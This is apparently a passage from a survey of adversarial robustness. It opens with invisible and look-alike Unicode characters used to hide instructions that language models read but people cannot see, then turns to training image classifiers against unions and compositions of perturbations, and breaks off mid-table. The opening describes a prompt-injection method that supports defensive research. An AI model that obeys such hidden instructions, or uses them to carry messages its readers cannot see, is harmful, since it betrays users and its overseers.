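Older language models often replaced an unfamiliar character with a marker for "unknown". Modern ones can break any character into smaller units, so, as *Out of Sight* (2026) explains, invisible characters still reach the model as input. Some models can read messages written in them. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested five leading models on instructions that people could not see and graded 8,308 outputs. OpenAI's models were better at decoding one form of invisible text and Anthropic's at another, perhaps because their training data or ways of splitting up text differ. Different attacks from the same imperceptible set can therefore succeed on different models.

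Substituting look-alike characters is less reliable. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models often recognise a substituted character and read it as the original. Some of the characters Unicode lists as look-alikes also look quite different to people, so those substitutions fall outside the imperceptible set.

These changes can survive outside the laboratory. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) sent messages containing invisible and look-alike characters over SMS and its successor, RCS. The characters arrived intact, and the messages looked the same on Android phones and iPhones. Such changes also have defensive uses. *Out of Sight* adds invisible characters to web pages to protect them from AI crawlers, and *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) hides text in assignments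 to catch students who paste in a chatbot's answer.

### Why photographs are harder

The definition of "imperceptible" is nearly exact for text because the software that draws the characters discards information before anyone looks at the screen. Displaying a photograph involves no comparable step, since the screen shows most changes to pixel values. Whether two photographs look the same therefore depends on the viewer's eyes and brain.

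Whether a change to a sound is audible also depends on the listener, but masking thresholds predict fairly well when one sound will hide another. Masking happens in photographs too. Speckle disappears on a gravel path, for example, and JPEG makes limited use of this effect. But researchers have no equally dependable threshold for photographs, and a threshold for noise would still not cover small shifts, bends and changes of tint.

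## Unions: defending against several perturbation types, one at a time

Each threat model for images leaves out changes that another includes, and a network trained against one type often remains vulnerable to others. The simplest remedy is to put several types on a list and let the attacker choose from it. The union of the threat models t₁, …, t_k is

t(x) = t₁(x) ∪ … ∪ t_k(x)

The attacker can choose a different type for each image but cannot mix types within one image. If t₁ allows faint noise and t₂ allows small rotations, the union contains noisy copies and rotated copies of a photograph, but generally not copies that are both noisy and rotated.

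Adding perturbation types to a union can cover more of the imperceptible set S(x), but the union also includes every visible change that any of them allows.

### Worst-case and average error

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define two error rates for a list of perturbation types. The average error is the mean of the error rates under each type. The worst-case error is the share of images on which at least one type causes a mistake, and union accuracy is one minus this share. Suppose a network faces noise and rotation on five images:

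| Image | Under noise | Under rotation | Under the union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Truck | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Frog | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| Ship | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Horse | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |

The error rate is 20% under noise and 40% under rotation, so the average error is 30%. But an attacker who picks the more effective type for each image succeeds on three of the five, a worst-case error of 60%. If noise fooled the network on the truck instead of the frog, the average would still be 30%, but the worst-case error would fall to 40%. Only the worst-case error depends on whether the two types fool the network on the same images.

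Tramèr and Boneh use average accuracy to study trade-offs between perturbation types, but consider worst-case accuracy more natural for security. The two measures can differ greatly in practice. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench leaderboard models against several norms. Their average accuracy across norms was 12.3 percentage points below their ℓ∞ accuracy, and their worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points below it.

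Tramèr and Boneh point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to a different perturbation type, may be robust to neither type. If the ensemble averages the two networks' scores, for example, a rotation can make the noise-robust network score a wrong label so highly that the ensemble chooses it, even though the rotation-robust network classifies the image correctly.

### The convex hull of two balls

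For an image with two pixels, the ℓ∞ ball in the union is a square and the ℓ1 ball is a diamond whose corners lie on the axes. With d pixel values and radii ε∞ and ε₁, neither ball contains the other if ε∞ < ε₁ < dε∞.

The convex hull of the two balls is the smallest set that contains both balls and every straight line segment between their points. It is larger than their union. For example, in two dimensions with ε∞ = 1 and ε₁ = 1.5, the perturbation (1.5, 0) is a corner of the ℓ1 ball and (1, 1) is a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. Their midpoint, (1.25, 0.5), is in the convex hull but in neither ball, because its ℓ∞ size is 1.25 and its ℓ1 size is 1.75.

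A linear classifier with two classes has a flat decision boundary. If both ends of a line are on the same side of it, so is everything in between, so robustness on the union implies robustness on the whole hull. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, calculated the largest ℓp ball that fits inside the hull. Its radius is

εₚ = ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q)

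where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞ and q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. The formula requires d ≥ 2 and ε∞ < ε₁ < dε∞. For p = 2, it simplifies to √(ε₁ε∞) when ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number. The largest ℓp ball inside the union itself has the radius

(ε∞^p + (ε₁ − ε∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p)

On MNIST, which has 784 pixels, Croce and Hein used ε₁ = 1 and ε∞ = 0.1. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the hull then has radius 0.32, compared with 0.105 for the union. The ratio between these two radii depends on ε₁ and ε∞, and can reach 3.8 for MNIST and 5.3 for CIFAR-10.

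With the common CIFAR-10 radii of 12 for ℓ1 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, the formulas give an ℓ2 radius of 0.61 for the hull and 0.22 for the union. The usual ℓ2 ball has radius 0.5, so it fits inside the hull but not the union. For a linear classifier, adding this ball to the list of perturbation types would make no difference.

Neural networks are not linear, but many are linear in pieces. A network built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, divides the space of images into regions and is linear within each. Croce and Hein's guarantee for such networks uses two distances from x: the distance to the edge of its region, and the distance to the nearest decision boundary of the linear function that applies there. Let ρ₁ be the smaller of the two when measured in the ℓ1 norm, and ρ∞ the smaller in the ℓ∞ norm. If the network classifies x correctly, no noise with an ℓp size below

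ρ₁ / (ρ₁/ρ∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q)

can change its answer, for any p between 1 and ∞, with α now the fractional part of ρ₁/ρ∞. Proving that the network is robust in the two balls is not enough for this larger guarantee, because its decision boundary could bend into the gap between them.

Croce and Hein also trained networks with a penalty that pushes both kinds of boundary away from the training images. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 2 for ℓ1, 0.1 for ℓ2 and 2/255 for ℓ∞, they certified 35.4% of 1,000 test images against the whole union. Accuracy under attack was 36.2%, so the certificate was nearly tight. None of the ten other training methods in the comparison gave a certified accuracy above 2%. However, clean accuracy fell to 53.0%, from 76.7% with ordinary training, and the radii were at most a quarter of the usual ones.

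### Mutually exclusive perturbations

Robustness to one perturbation type can rule out robustness to another. For a task with two labels, Tramèr and Boneh call two types mutually exclusive if no classifier has an average error below 1/2, which is no better than guessing. They proved that ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise are mutually exclusive on an artificial dataset. Each example has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and two kinds of feature:

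- One strong feature, x₀, equals y with a fixed probability of at least 1/2, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η is small and shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their sum has a mean of 300 or −300, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

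ℓ∞ noise of size 2η, or 0.06, barely changes the strong feature, because its value of 1 is much larger. But the noise can also move every weak feature by 0.06, which shifts their sum by 600 and turns its average from 300 to −300. ℓ1 noise with a total size of 2 has little effect on the weak features, because there are so many of them and their sum can change by at most 2. But an attacker can apply all of that noise to the strong feature and turn +1 into −1.

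The proof shows that a classifier gains nothing by using both kinds of feature. Consider an input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1. It could be a +1 example after ℓ∞ noise has flipped the weak features, or a −1 example after ℓ1 noise has flipped the strong one. Both cases produce the same distribution of inputs, so any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other. The classifier's accuracies against these two perturbations therefore add to 1. Stronger attacks can only lower these accuracies, so the average error and the worst-case error are both at least 1/2.

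The result for ℓ∞ noise and rotations is weaker. Tramèr and Boneh arranged the features in a grid and gave the strong feature some random variation. They treated a small rotation or shift as a rearrangement that can move the strong feature to any of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49. A classifier that ignores all N positions resists the rearrangement but depends on weak features that ℓ∞ noise can flip. The average error is at least 1/2 minus a term of order 1/√N, so a classifier may do slightly better than guessing.

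These theorems do not prove that the same conflict exists for photographs. Tramèr and Boneh stress that their dataset is much simpler than real data, and only hypothesize that networks learn superficial patterns with some of the same properties. There is also reason to think that imperceptible changes to a clear photograph cannot be mutually exclusive. A person who notices neither the noise nor the rotation still labels both altered copies correctly, so a classifier that withstands both types exists, and any conflict between them must come from how networks learn. In the artificial dataset, by contrast, nobody could recover the label from a conflicting input.

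### Three ways to train on a union

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two extensions of adversarial training. The first, "max", attacks each training image with every perturbation type on the list and trains on the altered copy with the highest loss. The second, "avg", trains on the altered copies from all the types. If every attack found the true worst case, "max" would solve the usual min-max problem with t(x) set to the union of the types. But a weak attack underestimates the loss for its type, so "max" will seldom select that type for training.

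Maini and colleagues objected that both methods search each ball separately and ignore the extra room that the others provide. Their alternative, multi steepest descent (MSD), is a single attack that considers every norm at every step. Maini and colleagues give this algorithm:

1. Start with no noise, δ = 0.
2. For each norm p on the list, take the step from δ that raises the loss fastest for a given step size in that norm. Project the result onto that norm's ball and call it δₚ.
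3. Calculate the loss at each x + δₚ, and replace δ with the δₚ that has the highest loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, then train on x + δ.

The step's direction depends on the norm. An ℓ∞ step moves every value by the same amount, while an ℓ2 step moves each value in proportion to its gradient. A pure ℓ1 step moves only the value with the largest gradient, which makes the search very slow. Tramèr and Boneh therefore designed an ℓ1 attack that moves a chosen percentage of the values at once, and MSD can use a similar step.

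Every round of MSD ends with a projection, so the final noise always lies in one of the balls. The search can move from one ball to another between rounds, which separate attacks cannot do.

All three methods need more computation as perturbation types are added. "Max" and "avg" run a complete attack for every type, so their computation grows in proportion to the number of types. MSD can share one gradient calculation among all the norms in a round, but still needs a projection and a loss calculation for each. Tramèr and Boneh note that a faster method would have to search several sets efficiently even when they hardly overlap.

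### Results on CIFAR-10

Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 and an ℓ1 radius of 2,000/255, or about 7.8. They tested each network on 1,000 images.

| Training | Accuracy under ℓ∞ | Accuracy under ℓ1 | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| "Avg" | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| "Max" | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

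Both methods beat the specialised networks on the union. Tramèr and Boneh also compared them with a hypothetical network that matched each specialist on its own perturbation type and made its errors on the same images under both types. That network would score 66.2% on the union, and "Max" scored 61.1%. This was close to the average accuracy of "Max" on the two types, 64.1%, so it tended to withstand both types on an image or neither.

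The results for ℓ∞ noise combined with rotations and shifts were similar, at 65.7% against a ceiling of 71.0%. Part of the shortfall here was avoidable, because rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at the edges. A system could check for these pixels and send the image to the rotation specialist if they are present, or to the ℓ∞ specialist if not. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this would give the best possible average accuracy, but the network trained with "avg" did not learn to do it. The networks in both experiments also reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so their trouble was in generalising to new images.

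A weak specialist can make the ceiling too low. Maini and colleagues used radii of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Their ℓ1 specialist kept only 7.9% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, which would have been the ceiling by Tramèr and Boneh's rule. Yet MSD reached a union accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for "avg" and 34.9% for "max".

The lower figure of 47.0% does not indicate a weaker defense than the 61.1%, because this experiment used larger radii, a third norm, and different networks and attacks. The ranking of the two simpler methods also varies between experiments. "Avg" beat "max" in this one, but "max" beat "avg" in Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 tests and in Maini and colleagues' own MNIST tests.

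### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist near an input but the gradients don't help an attack find them. The network then looks robust to PGD and other gradient-based attacks. Training on a union of perturbation types can produce this effect, as Tramèr and Boneh found on MNIST.

One network trained on ℓ∞ noise of up to 0.3 learned first-layer thresholds that ignore pixel values below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so ℓ∞ noise of that size cannot push them past the threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can raise a few pixels much further and produce a large response. But the gradient of those filters is zero at pixel value 0, so PGD cannot use it to find which pixels to raise.

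This network kept 78.1% accuracy under an ℓ2 version of PGD but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels. A network trained directly on ℓ2 noise kept 74.7% under ℓ2 PGD and 81.7% under the Boundary Attack. Adversarial training with PGD can therefore favor masked gradients over real robustness.

The networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on all three norms learned the same thresholds. With "max", union accuracy on MNIST was 52.4%, even though separate networks could resist each norm fairly well. Using the same radii and a wider set of attacks, Maini and colleagues measured 42.1% for "max" and 58.4% for MSD, whose networks learned fewer thresholds. MSD was also easier to tune, with union accuracy above 50% in about 40% of the training configurations they tried, while "max" passed 40% in a tenth of them.

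Measuring union accuracy reliably therefore requires strong attacks for every perturbation type in the union, including some attacks that do not use gradients. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built sets of complementary attacks for the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Their ℓ2 set matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences with a budget of 4,000 queries to the network, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

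### RAMP and S2O

Jiang and Singh (2024) report in *RAMP* that a network that already resists ℓ∞ perturbations loses much of that robustness after a single pass through the data when it is trained on ℓ1 perturbations. Their method tries to add ℓ1 robustness without losing ℓ∞ robustness.

They attack only with the two norms whose balls have the largest volumes, which are ℓ∞ and ℓ1 at the common CIFAR-10 radii. They leave out the ℓ2 ball because it lies mostly inside the convex hull of the other two, consistent with the hull's ℓ2 radius of 0.61. For each training image, RAMP makes one altered copy per norm and minimises

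L_max + λ L_KL

L_max is the loss on the worse of the two copies, as in "max". L_KL, weighted by λ, applies only to images that the network still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack. It measures how far the predicted probabilities for the ℓ1 copy differ from those for the ℓ∞ copy, which pushes the network's predictions on the ℓ1 copy toward those on the ℓ∞ copy. To protect clean accuracy, RAMP also compares the parameter changes from ordinary and adversarial training layer by layer, and mixes the useful parts of the ordinary changes into the adversarial ones.

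On CIFAR-10, a network trained from scratch with RAMP reached a union accuracy of 44.6% under AutoAttack and a clean accuracy of 81.2%. Fine-tuning existing robust networks gave union accuracies of up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. Against a group of attacks that RAMP did not use in training, union accuracy was 26.1%. Jiang and Singh present this as better generalisation than earlier methods, but robustness on the three norm balls evidently carries over only partly to other attacks.

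In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) added a penalty that discourages correlations among a network's weights. They derived it from a theoretical bound on how much worse a network does on new attacked images than on its training images. The penalty increases training time by about 20%. Combined with RAMP, it raised union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.1% to 59.9% at one set of radii and from 37.1% to 37.5% at another.

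Jin and colleagues also list results of 56.4% and 35.6% for Tramèr and Boneh's 2019 approach at the same radii. Measured this way, better training methods have added only 3.5 and 1.9 points since 2019, and the choice of radii makes a much larger difference.

| Method | Radii for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 | Clean accuracy | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Max" (Tramèr and Boneh) | 4/255, not included, 7.8 | 91.2% | 61.1% |
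| MSD (Maini and colleagues) | 0.03, 0.5, 12 | 81.1% | 47.0% |
| RAMP (Jiang and Singh) | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 81.2% | 44.6% |
| RAMP with S2O (Jin and colleagues) | 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 87.1% | 59.9% |
| RAMP with S2O (Jin and colleagues) | 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 74.9% | 37.5% |

The radii also determine which perturbation type sets the union accuracy. In Jin and colleagues' first setting, union accuracy equals ℓ1 accuracy for all four methods they compare, so the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks add no errors. In the second setting, accuracy is 37.6% under the ℓ2 attack and 37.5% under the union, so the ℓ2 attack causes almost all the errors. A union of three balls can therefore be only slightly harder for a network than the hardest of the three, even if the union covers more of S(x).

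Rankings also depend on the radii. When Scionis and colleagues varied the radius of a single norm, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two under ℓ∞. A union has a separate radius for each norm, so the ranking can change in more ways.

Harder datasets leave more room for improvement. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) divides the work among several expert networks and chooses how to use them for each input. It reports union accuracies of 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on a version of ImageNet, both with 100 classes. MSD scored 15.21% and 35.84%.

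### A list of 21 attacks

Three norm balls still leave out most of the geometric and colour changes that people may not notice. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained on the three norms, an attack based on a perceptual distance, and 17 other attacks that include blur, fog, snow, JPEG changes and elastic distortion.

They first measured how training on one attack affects robustness to the others. Starting from a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ noise, they fine-tuned it on one attack after another, with three passes through the data for each. After each stage, they recorded the change in accuracy under every attack. The results form an 11-by-11 matrix of interference between attacks.

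The entries add up to −0.355, an average loss of about 0.3 percentage points per entry. The individual effects were much larger and not symmetric. Training on ℓ∞ noise raised ℓ2 accuracy by 7.7 points, but training on ℓ2 noise lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 10.5 points. Training on Gabor noise, a pattern of fine stripes, helped against many other attacks, while training on JPEG changes did the most harm.

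The matrix is only a rough guide to which types conflict. Each stage started from the previous stage's network, so the order of training may explain some of the asymmetry. Training on an attack that alters blocks of pixels even reduced robustness to that same attack. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because training was still unstable after so few passes.

Their training method treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying the others. Each training step works as follows:

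1. Give each attack a score based on how quickly its own loss has been falling and how the losses under other attacks have changed when the network trained on it.
2. Add a bonus for attacks that the method has rarely chosen.
3. Pick one attack at random, with higher scores more likely, and train on it.

Fine-tuning with the bandit method took 2,408 seconds on average over three datasets, compared with 47,241 seconds for "avg" on all 21 attacks. Nearly all of this saving comes from using one attack per step, since choosing attacks at random with fixed probabilities took 2,387 seconds. The gain in robustness was small. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy under attack was 51.79% for the bandit method, 51.46% for "avg" and 51.41% for random choice, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points across five runs.

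These are weighted averages in which the three norms count for half and the other 18 attacks for the rest. Wang and colleagues do not report union accuracy in these tests. With an average of about 52%, union accuracy could be anywhere from zero to the accuracy under the most damaging attack, depending on how much the errors overlap.

They also chose the strengths of the 18 other attacks by their effect on the network, not by what people can see. They adjusted most of them until the original CIFAR-10 network classified between 20% and 60% of the images correctly. If that network ignored a subtle change, the change would therefore be made stronger, whether or not people would notice it. The longer list includes more kinds of change, but strengths chosen this way are no evidence that the union stays inside S(x).

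## Compositions: applying several perturbation types to one input

A union lets the attacker add noise to a photograph or rotate it, but not both. A composition allows both, because the attacker applies t₂ to the result of t₁. The set t₂(t₁(x)) contains the union t₁(x) ∪ t₂(x) whenever each step may leave the image unchanged, because the attacker can then skip either one. Noise balls, rotations and flow fields meet this condition, since the noise, the angle and the shifts can all be zero. A compulsory change does not meet it, and can exclude part of the union. If the second step saves every picture as a low-quality JPEG, for example, the composition loses the uncompressed noisy copies that the first step allowed.

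When the condition holds, a composition covers at least as much of the imperceptible set S(x) as the union of its parts, and a network's true robust accuracy under the composition cannot be higher than under the union.

### An image that needs both changes

In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi proved that composing a brightness change with noise produces images that neither change can produce alone. Two pixels are enough to see why. Let x = (0.5, 0.8). The attacker may first multiply both pixels by the same number c, between 0.9 and 1.1, which changes the brightness by up to 10%. The attacker may then add noise of up to 0.03 to each pixel. The image (0.48, 0.72) needs both steps:

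1. Noise alone cannot reach it, because the second pixel would have to fall by 0.08.
2. A brightness change alone cannot reach it, because the first pixel needs c = 0.96 and the second needs c = 0.9.
3. Multiplying by 0.9 gives (0.45, 0.72), and adding 0.03 to the first pixel then gives (0.48, 0.72).

The general proof works the same way for any greyscale picture with at least two pixels. The noise limit is ε₁ and the brightness limit is ε₂, with ε₂ > ε₁. The attacker dims the whole picture by the proportion ε₂ and adds ε₁ back to one pixel. Noise alone cannot match this if some other pixel has dimmed by more than ε₁, which requires that pixel to start out brighter than ε₁/ε₂. In the example that threshold is 0.3, and a 10% change to any darker pixel is small enough to count as noise.

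Laidlaw and Feizi state the theorem for sets of images, but in the proof they compare the new image with only one original. The theorem is best read as a result about a single image, because no new image could be added to a set that already contained every possible image.

If the two pixel values are coordinates on a plane, brightness changes alone trace a line segment from (0.45, 0.72) to (0.55, 0.88). Noise alone fills a square, 0.06 wide, centred on x. The composition slides this square along the segment and sweeps out a tube. The union is only the square with a thin line sticking out at each end. The square has an area of 0.0036 and the tube 0.0192, more than five times as much.

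For a CIFAR-10 photograph with an average colour value of 0.5, the same calculation gives a tube with about 5,000 times the volume of the noise ball. In 3,072 dimensions, a noise radius only 0.3% larger would add about as much volume, but it would not let the attacker dim the picture by 10%. The composition's main contribution is that it reaches much further in one direction.

### Flow fields and noise

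Jordan and colleagues proved a similar theorem for noise combined with flow fields, which let each pixel take its colour from a nearby point. Suppose noise may change each pixel by up to δ, and flow may shift each pixel by up to ε pixels horizontally and vertically, where ε is at most 1. The proof uses two pixels:

- A pixel p in a flat area, which differs from each of its eight neighbours by less than δ/(2ε).
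- A pixel q at an edge, which differs from a pixel directly beside, above or below it by more than δ/ε.

Flow replaces p with a weighted average of p and three of its neighbours. If p differs from its neighbours by at most C, flow changes p by at most 2εC, which is less than δ, so noise can change p more than flow can. At q, flow can take the colour from a point ε pixels towards the contrasting neighbour, which changes q by more than δ, the most that noise can change it. An attacker who applies the full noise to p and the full flow to q therefore makes an image that neither method could make alone.

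With noise of up to 8 levels and shifts of up to half a pixel, the two thresholds are 8 and 16 levels. In a photograph of a dark roof against the sky, a sky pixel might be within 2 levels of its neighbours, while a pixel on the edge of the roof might be 100 levels darker than the sky above it. Noise can change either pixel by up to 8 levels. Flow can change the sky pixel by at most 1.5 levels but can brighten the roof pixel by 50. Only the composition can brighten the sky pixel by 8 levels and the roof pixel by 50 in the same image.

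Flow alone cannot produce the change at the flat pixel, and noise alone cannot produce the change at the edge pixel. The picture needs some contrast, because flow does nothing to a blank picture and the composition then allows no more than noise does. The flat area only makes the proof easier, since adding noise to the roof pixel after the flow would brighten it by 58 levels, which neither method can do alone.

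Jordan and colleagues checked 384 random CIFAR-10 images and found both kinds of pixel in every one, so the theorem applies to practically any photograph.

### Splitting a fixed budget

An attacker who applies two perturbation types, each up to its full limit, may do better simply because the total change is larger. Tramèr and Boneh remove this advantage by making the attacker divide a fixed budget between the two types. For each image, the attacker chooses a share β between 0 and 1, then combines a change of the first type, within β times its usual limit, with a change of the second type, within 1 − β times its limit. If the usual limits are 4/255 for noise and 30° for rotation, an even split allows noise of 2/255 and a rotation of 15°. The attacker can still use the whole budget on one type, so the resulting set contains the union of the two types, and it lies inside the full composition.

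For two norm balls, these mixtures fill the convex hull of the two balls, so against a linear classifier they are no stronger than the better of the two types alone. Suppose the first type of noise can lower the correct label's score by up to 3 points and the second by up to 4. An even split lowers it by at most 3.5 points, and no split lowers it by more than the 4 points that the second type achieves alone. An attacker who could use both limits in full could lower it by up to 7 points, so the full composition is stronger even against a linear classifier.

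Rotation differs because a small part of its budget can have most of the effect. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial dataset, a rotation or shift can move the strong feature to any of N positions, and the most harmful position may need very little of the budget. In their proof, they construct an input that a linear classifier labels correctly with a margin of 1.1 units. Full-strength noise and moving the strong feature each remove 1 unit, so neither alone causes an error. With N = 49, the harmful move uses only 2/49 of the rotation budget, which leaves noise at 96% of full strength. Together they remove 1.96 units, which is enough to change the predicted label.

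Mixing two norms can also help an attacker against a non-linear classifier. Tramèr and Boneh give an example in which one such classifier has a worst-case error of at most 35% on the union of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise. An attacker who uses two-thirds of the budget for ℓ∞ noise and one-third for ℓ1 noise can set the strong feature to zero and shift the average of every weak feature to zero. The input then no longer depends on the label, so every classifier has an error of at least 50%.

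They also tested the real networks that they had trained with the "max" method.

| Dataset | Perturbation types | Union accuracy | Accuracy under a split budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ noise; rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ noise; rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ noise; ℓ1 noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Tramèr and Boneh regard the mixture of two norms as no stronger than the union. This fits earlier evidence that networks are close to linear near each image, though accuracy did fall by three points. Accuracy fell much more when the mixture included rotation, even though the search was weaker. Tramèr and Boneh tried every rotation and shift on a grid for the union but only random ones for the mixtures, so the true accuracies under mixtures could be lower than 62.6% and 56.0%.

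### Using every limit in full

Jordan and colleagues let the attacker use the full limit for each perturbation type. On CIFAR-10, they allowed noise of up to 8/255 and flow of up to 1.6 pixels, and used PGD to adjust both together.

| Network trained on | Accuracy under noise | Accuracy under flow | Accuracy under noise and flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 38.1% | 14.0% | 5.4% |
| Flow | 0.4% | 23.9% | 0.1% |
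| Noise and flow together | 36.7% | 24.3% | 9.7% |

The network trained on the composition is almost as accurate under noise as the network trained only on noise, and slightly more accurate under flow than the network trained only on flow. It still fails on more than 90% of images when the attacker uses both.

The table does not show how much of this comes from composing the changes. Union accuracy for the noise-trained network could be anything up to 14.0%, so noise alone might have fooled it on some of the images that account for the drop from 14.0% to 5.4%. Results with smaller limits, all on the network trained on the composition, are more informative. Half of each limit left that network 28.2% accurate, so the even split was weaker than full flow alone. But adding a quarter of the flow limit to the full noise limit cut accuracy from 36.1% to 22.8%. Most of the composition's strength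 against this network therefore seems to come from adding one change to another, not from splitting a fixed budget between them.

Small rotations and shifts had a similar effect. The noise-trained network was 58.9% accurate under rotations of up to 7.5° and shifts of up to 3.2 pixels, 38.1% accurate under noise alone, and 18.7% accurate under all three combined. Jordan and colleagues searched for the angles and shifts with PGD, which Engstrom and colleagues had found much weaker than trying a grid of values, so these figures may also be too high.

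Laidlaw and Feizi added a third step, the colour function of ReColorAdv. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a version of adversarial training that also penalises differences between predictions for clean and altered copies of an image. During training, images were altered only with noise.

| Attack on the TRADES network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Colour | 59.2% |
| Noise | 53.6% |
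| Flow | 26.6% |
| Colour and noise | 22.0% |
| Colour and flow | 17.5% |
| Flow and noise | 8.6% |
| Colour, flow and noise | 5.7% |

Noise and colour are the two weakest attacks in the table, but together they are stronger than flow. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network on all three steps, but it kept only 3.6% accuracy under the three-step attack and 7.3% under noise alone. The TRADES network did better against every attack they tried, including colour and flow, which it was not trained on.

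Part of the difficulty may be finding the strongest attack. For a network trained on colour and noise, the three-step attack reduced accuracy to 4.6%, but flow alone reduced it to 2.7%. An attacker with all three steps could have used flow and skipped the others, so the true accuracy under the composition is at most 2.7%. A composition has more settings to search, and PGD does not always find the better ones. This also weakens adversarial training, because a network learns little from an attack that misses its worst errors.

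### The order of the steps

The order of the steps can change which images the attacker can reach. With x = (0.5, 0.8) again, dimming by 10% and then adding noise can produce (0.48, 0.69), but adding the noise first cannot. In that image, the first pixel is 69.6% of the second. Noise of 0.03 can raise the original ratio of 62.5% only to 0.53/0.77, or 68.8%, and dimming then leaves the ratio unchanged because it multiplies both pixels by the same number.

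Jordan and colleagues found that order made no significant difference to their attacks. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, found a large difference with a longer list of steps:

| Step | Limit |
|---|---|
| Hue | Any rotation of the colour wheel |
| Saturation | Multiply by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Contrast | Multiply by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | Add or subtract up to 0.2 |
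| Rotation | Up to 10° either way |
| ℓ∞ noise | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |

The hue limit allows a red car to become green, so Hsiung and colleagues did not build this composition from imperceptible parts.

Six steps have 720 possible orders, and trying 20 settings for each of the first five steps would take 3.2 million combinations for every order. Their attack searches for both the order and the settings:

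1. Pick an order and run the steps one after another. For each step, use PGD to find the setting that most increases the loss, starting from the image that the previous step produced.
2. Keep a table of weights with a row for each position in the order and a column for each type of change. Every row and every column adds up to 1.
3. Build a substitute image. At each position, apply all six changes separately and average the results, using the weights in that row.
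4. Calculate how the loss on the substitute image depends on the weights, and raise the weights that increase it. Rescale the table so that its rows and columns again add up to 1.
5. Convert the table into a definite order, with one position for each type, and repeat.

The attack uses a substitute image because the order of the changes is a discrete choice, which has no gradient. The substitute blends all the changes, so the loss varies smoothly with the weights. During testing, the attack runs for at most five rounds and stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image.

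Applying all six steps in random order reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ noise to 10.8%, and applying them in the learned order reduced it to 3.7%. Hsiung and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison ten times with different starting points and found a statistically significant difference for every network.

Results from two-step attacks suggest a reason. On ImageNet, changing the contrast and then adding noise fooled an ℓ∞-trained network on 58.2% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 48.8% when the noise was added first. For rotation and noise, the rates were 60.6% with the noise last and 52.5% with the noise first. When the noise comes last, the attack calculates it to fit the final image, whereas a later change can make earlier noise less effective.

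This may partly explain the disagreement with Jordan and colleagues, who adjusted all the steps together, so the noise could adapt to later steps. But when Hsiung and colleagues also adjusted all the settings together, the learned order still raised the success rate against the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network from 57.7% to 72.0%. They used a longer list of perturbations and allowed stronger colour changes, so order could have a larger effect. Searching one step at a time raised the success rate further, to 95.8%. They suggest that adjusting all the settings together is a harder search because there are more variables.

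### Training on compositions

Hsiung and colleagues built their defence by putting the six-step attack inside the usual min-max problem. They started from networks that already resisted ℓ∞ noise, because training from scratch was unstable. One version used random orders and another used learned orders. Using learned orders increased training time on CIFAR-10 from about 16 hours to 28 on eight graphics processors. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies for networks of the same design. AutoAttack here uses only ℓ∞ noise, and the last two columns use learned orders.

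| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Five steps without noise | All six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
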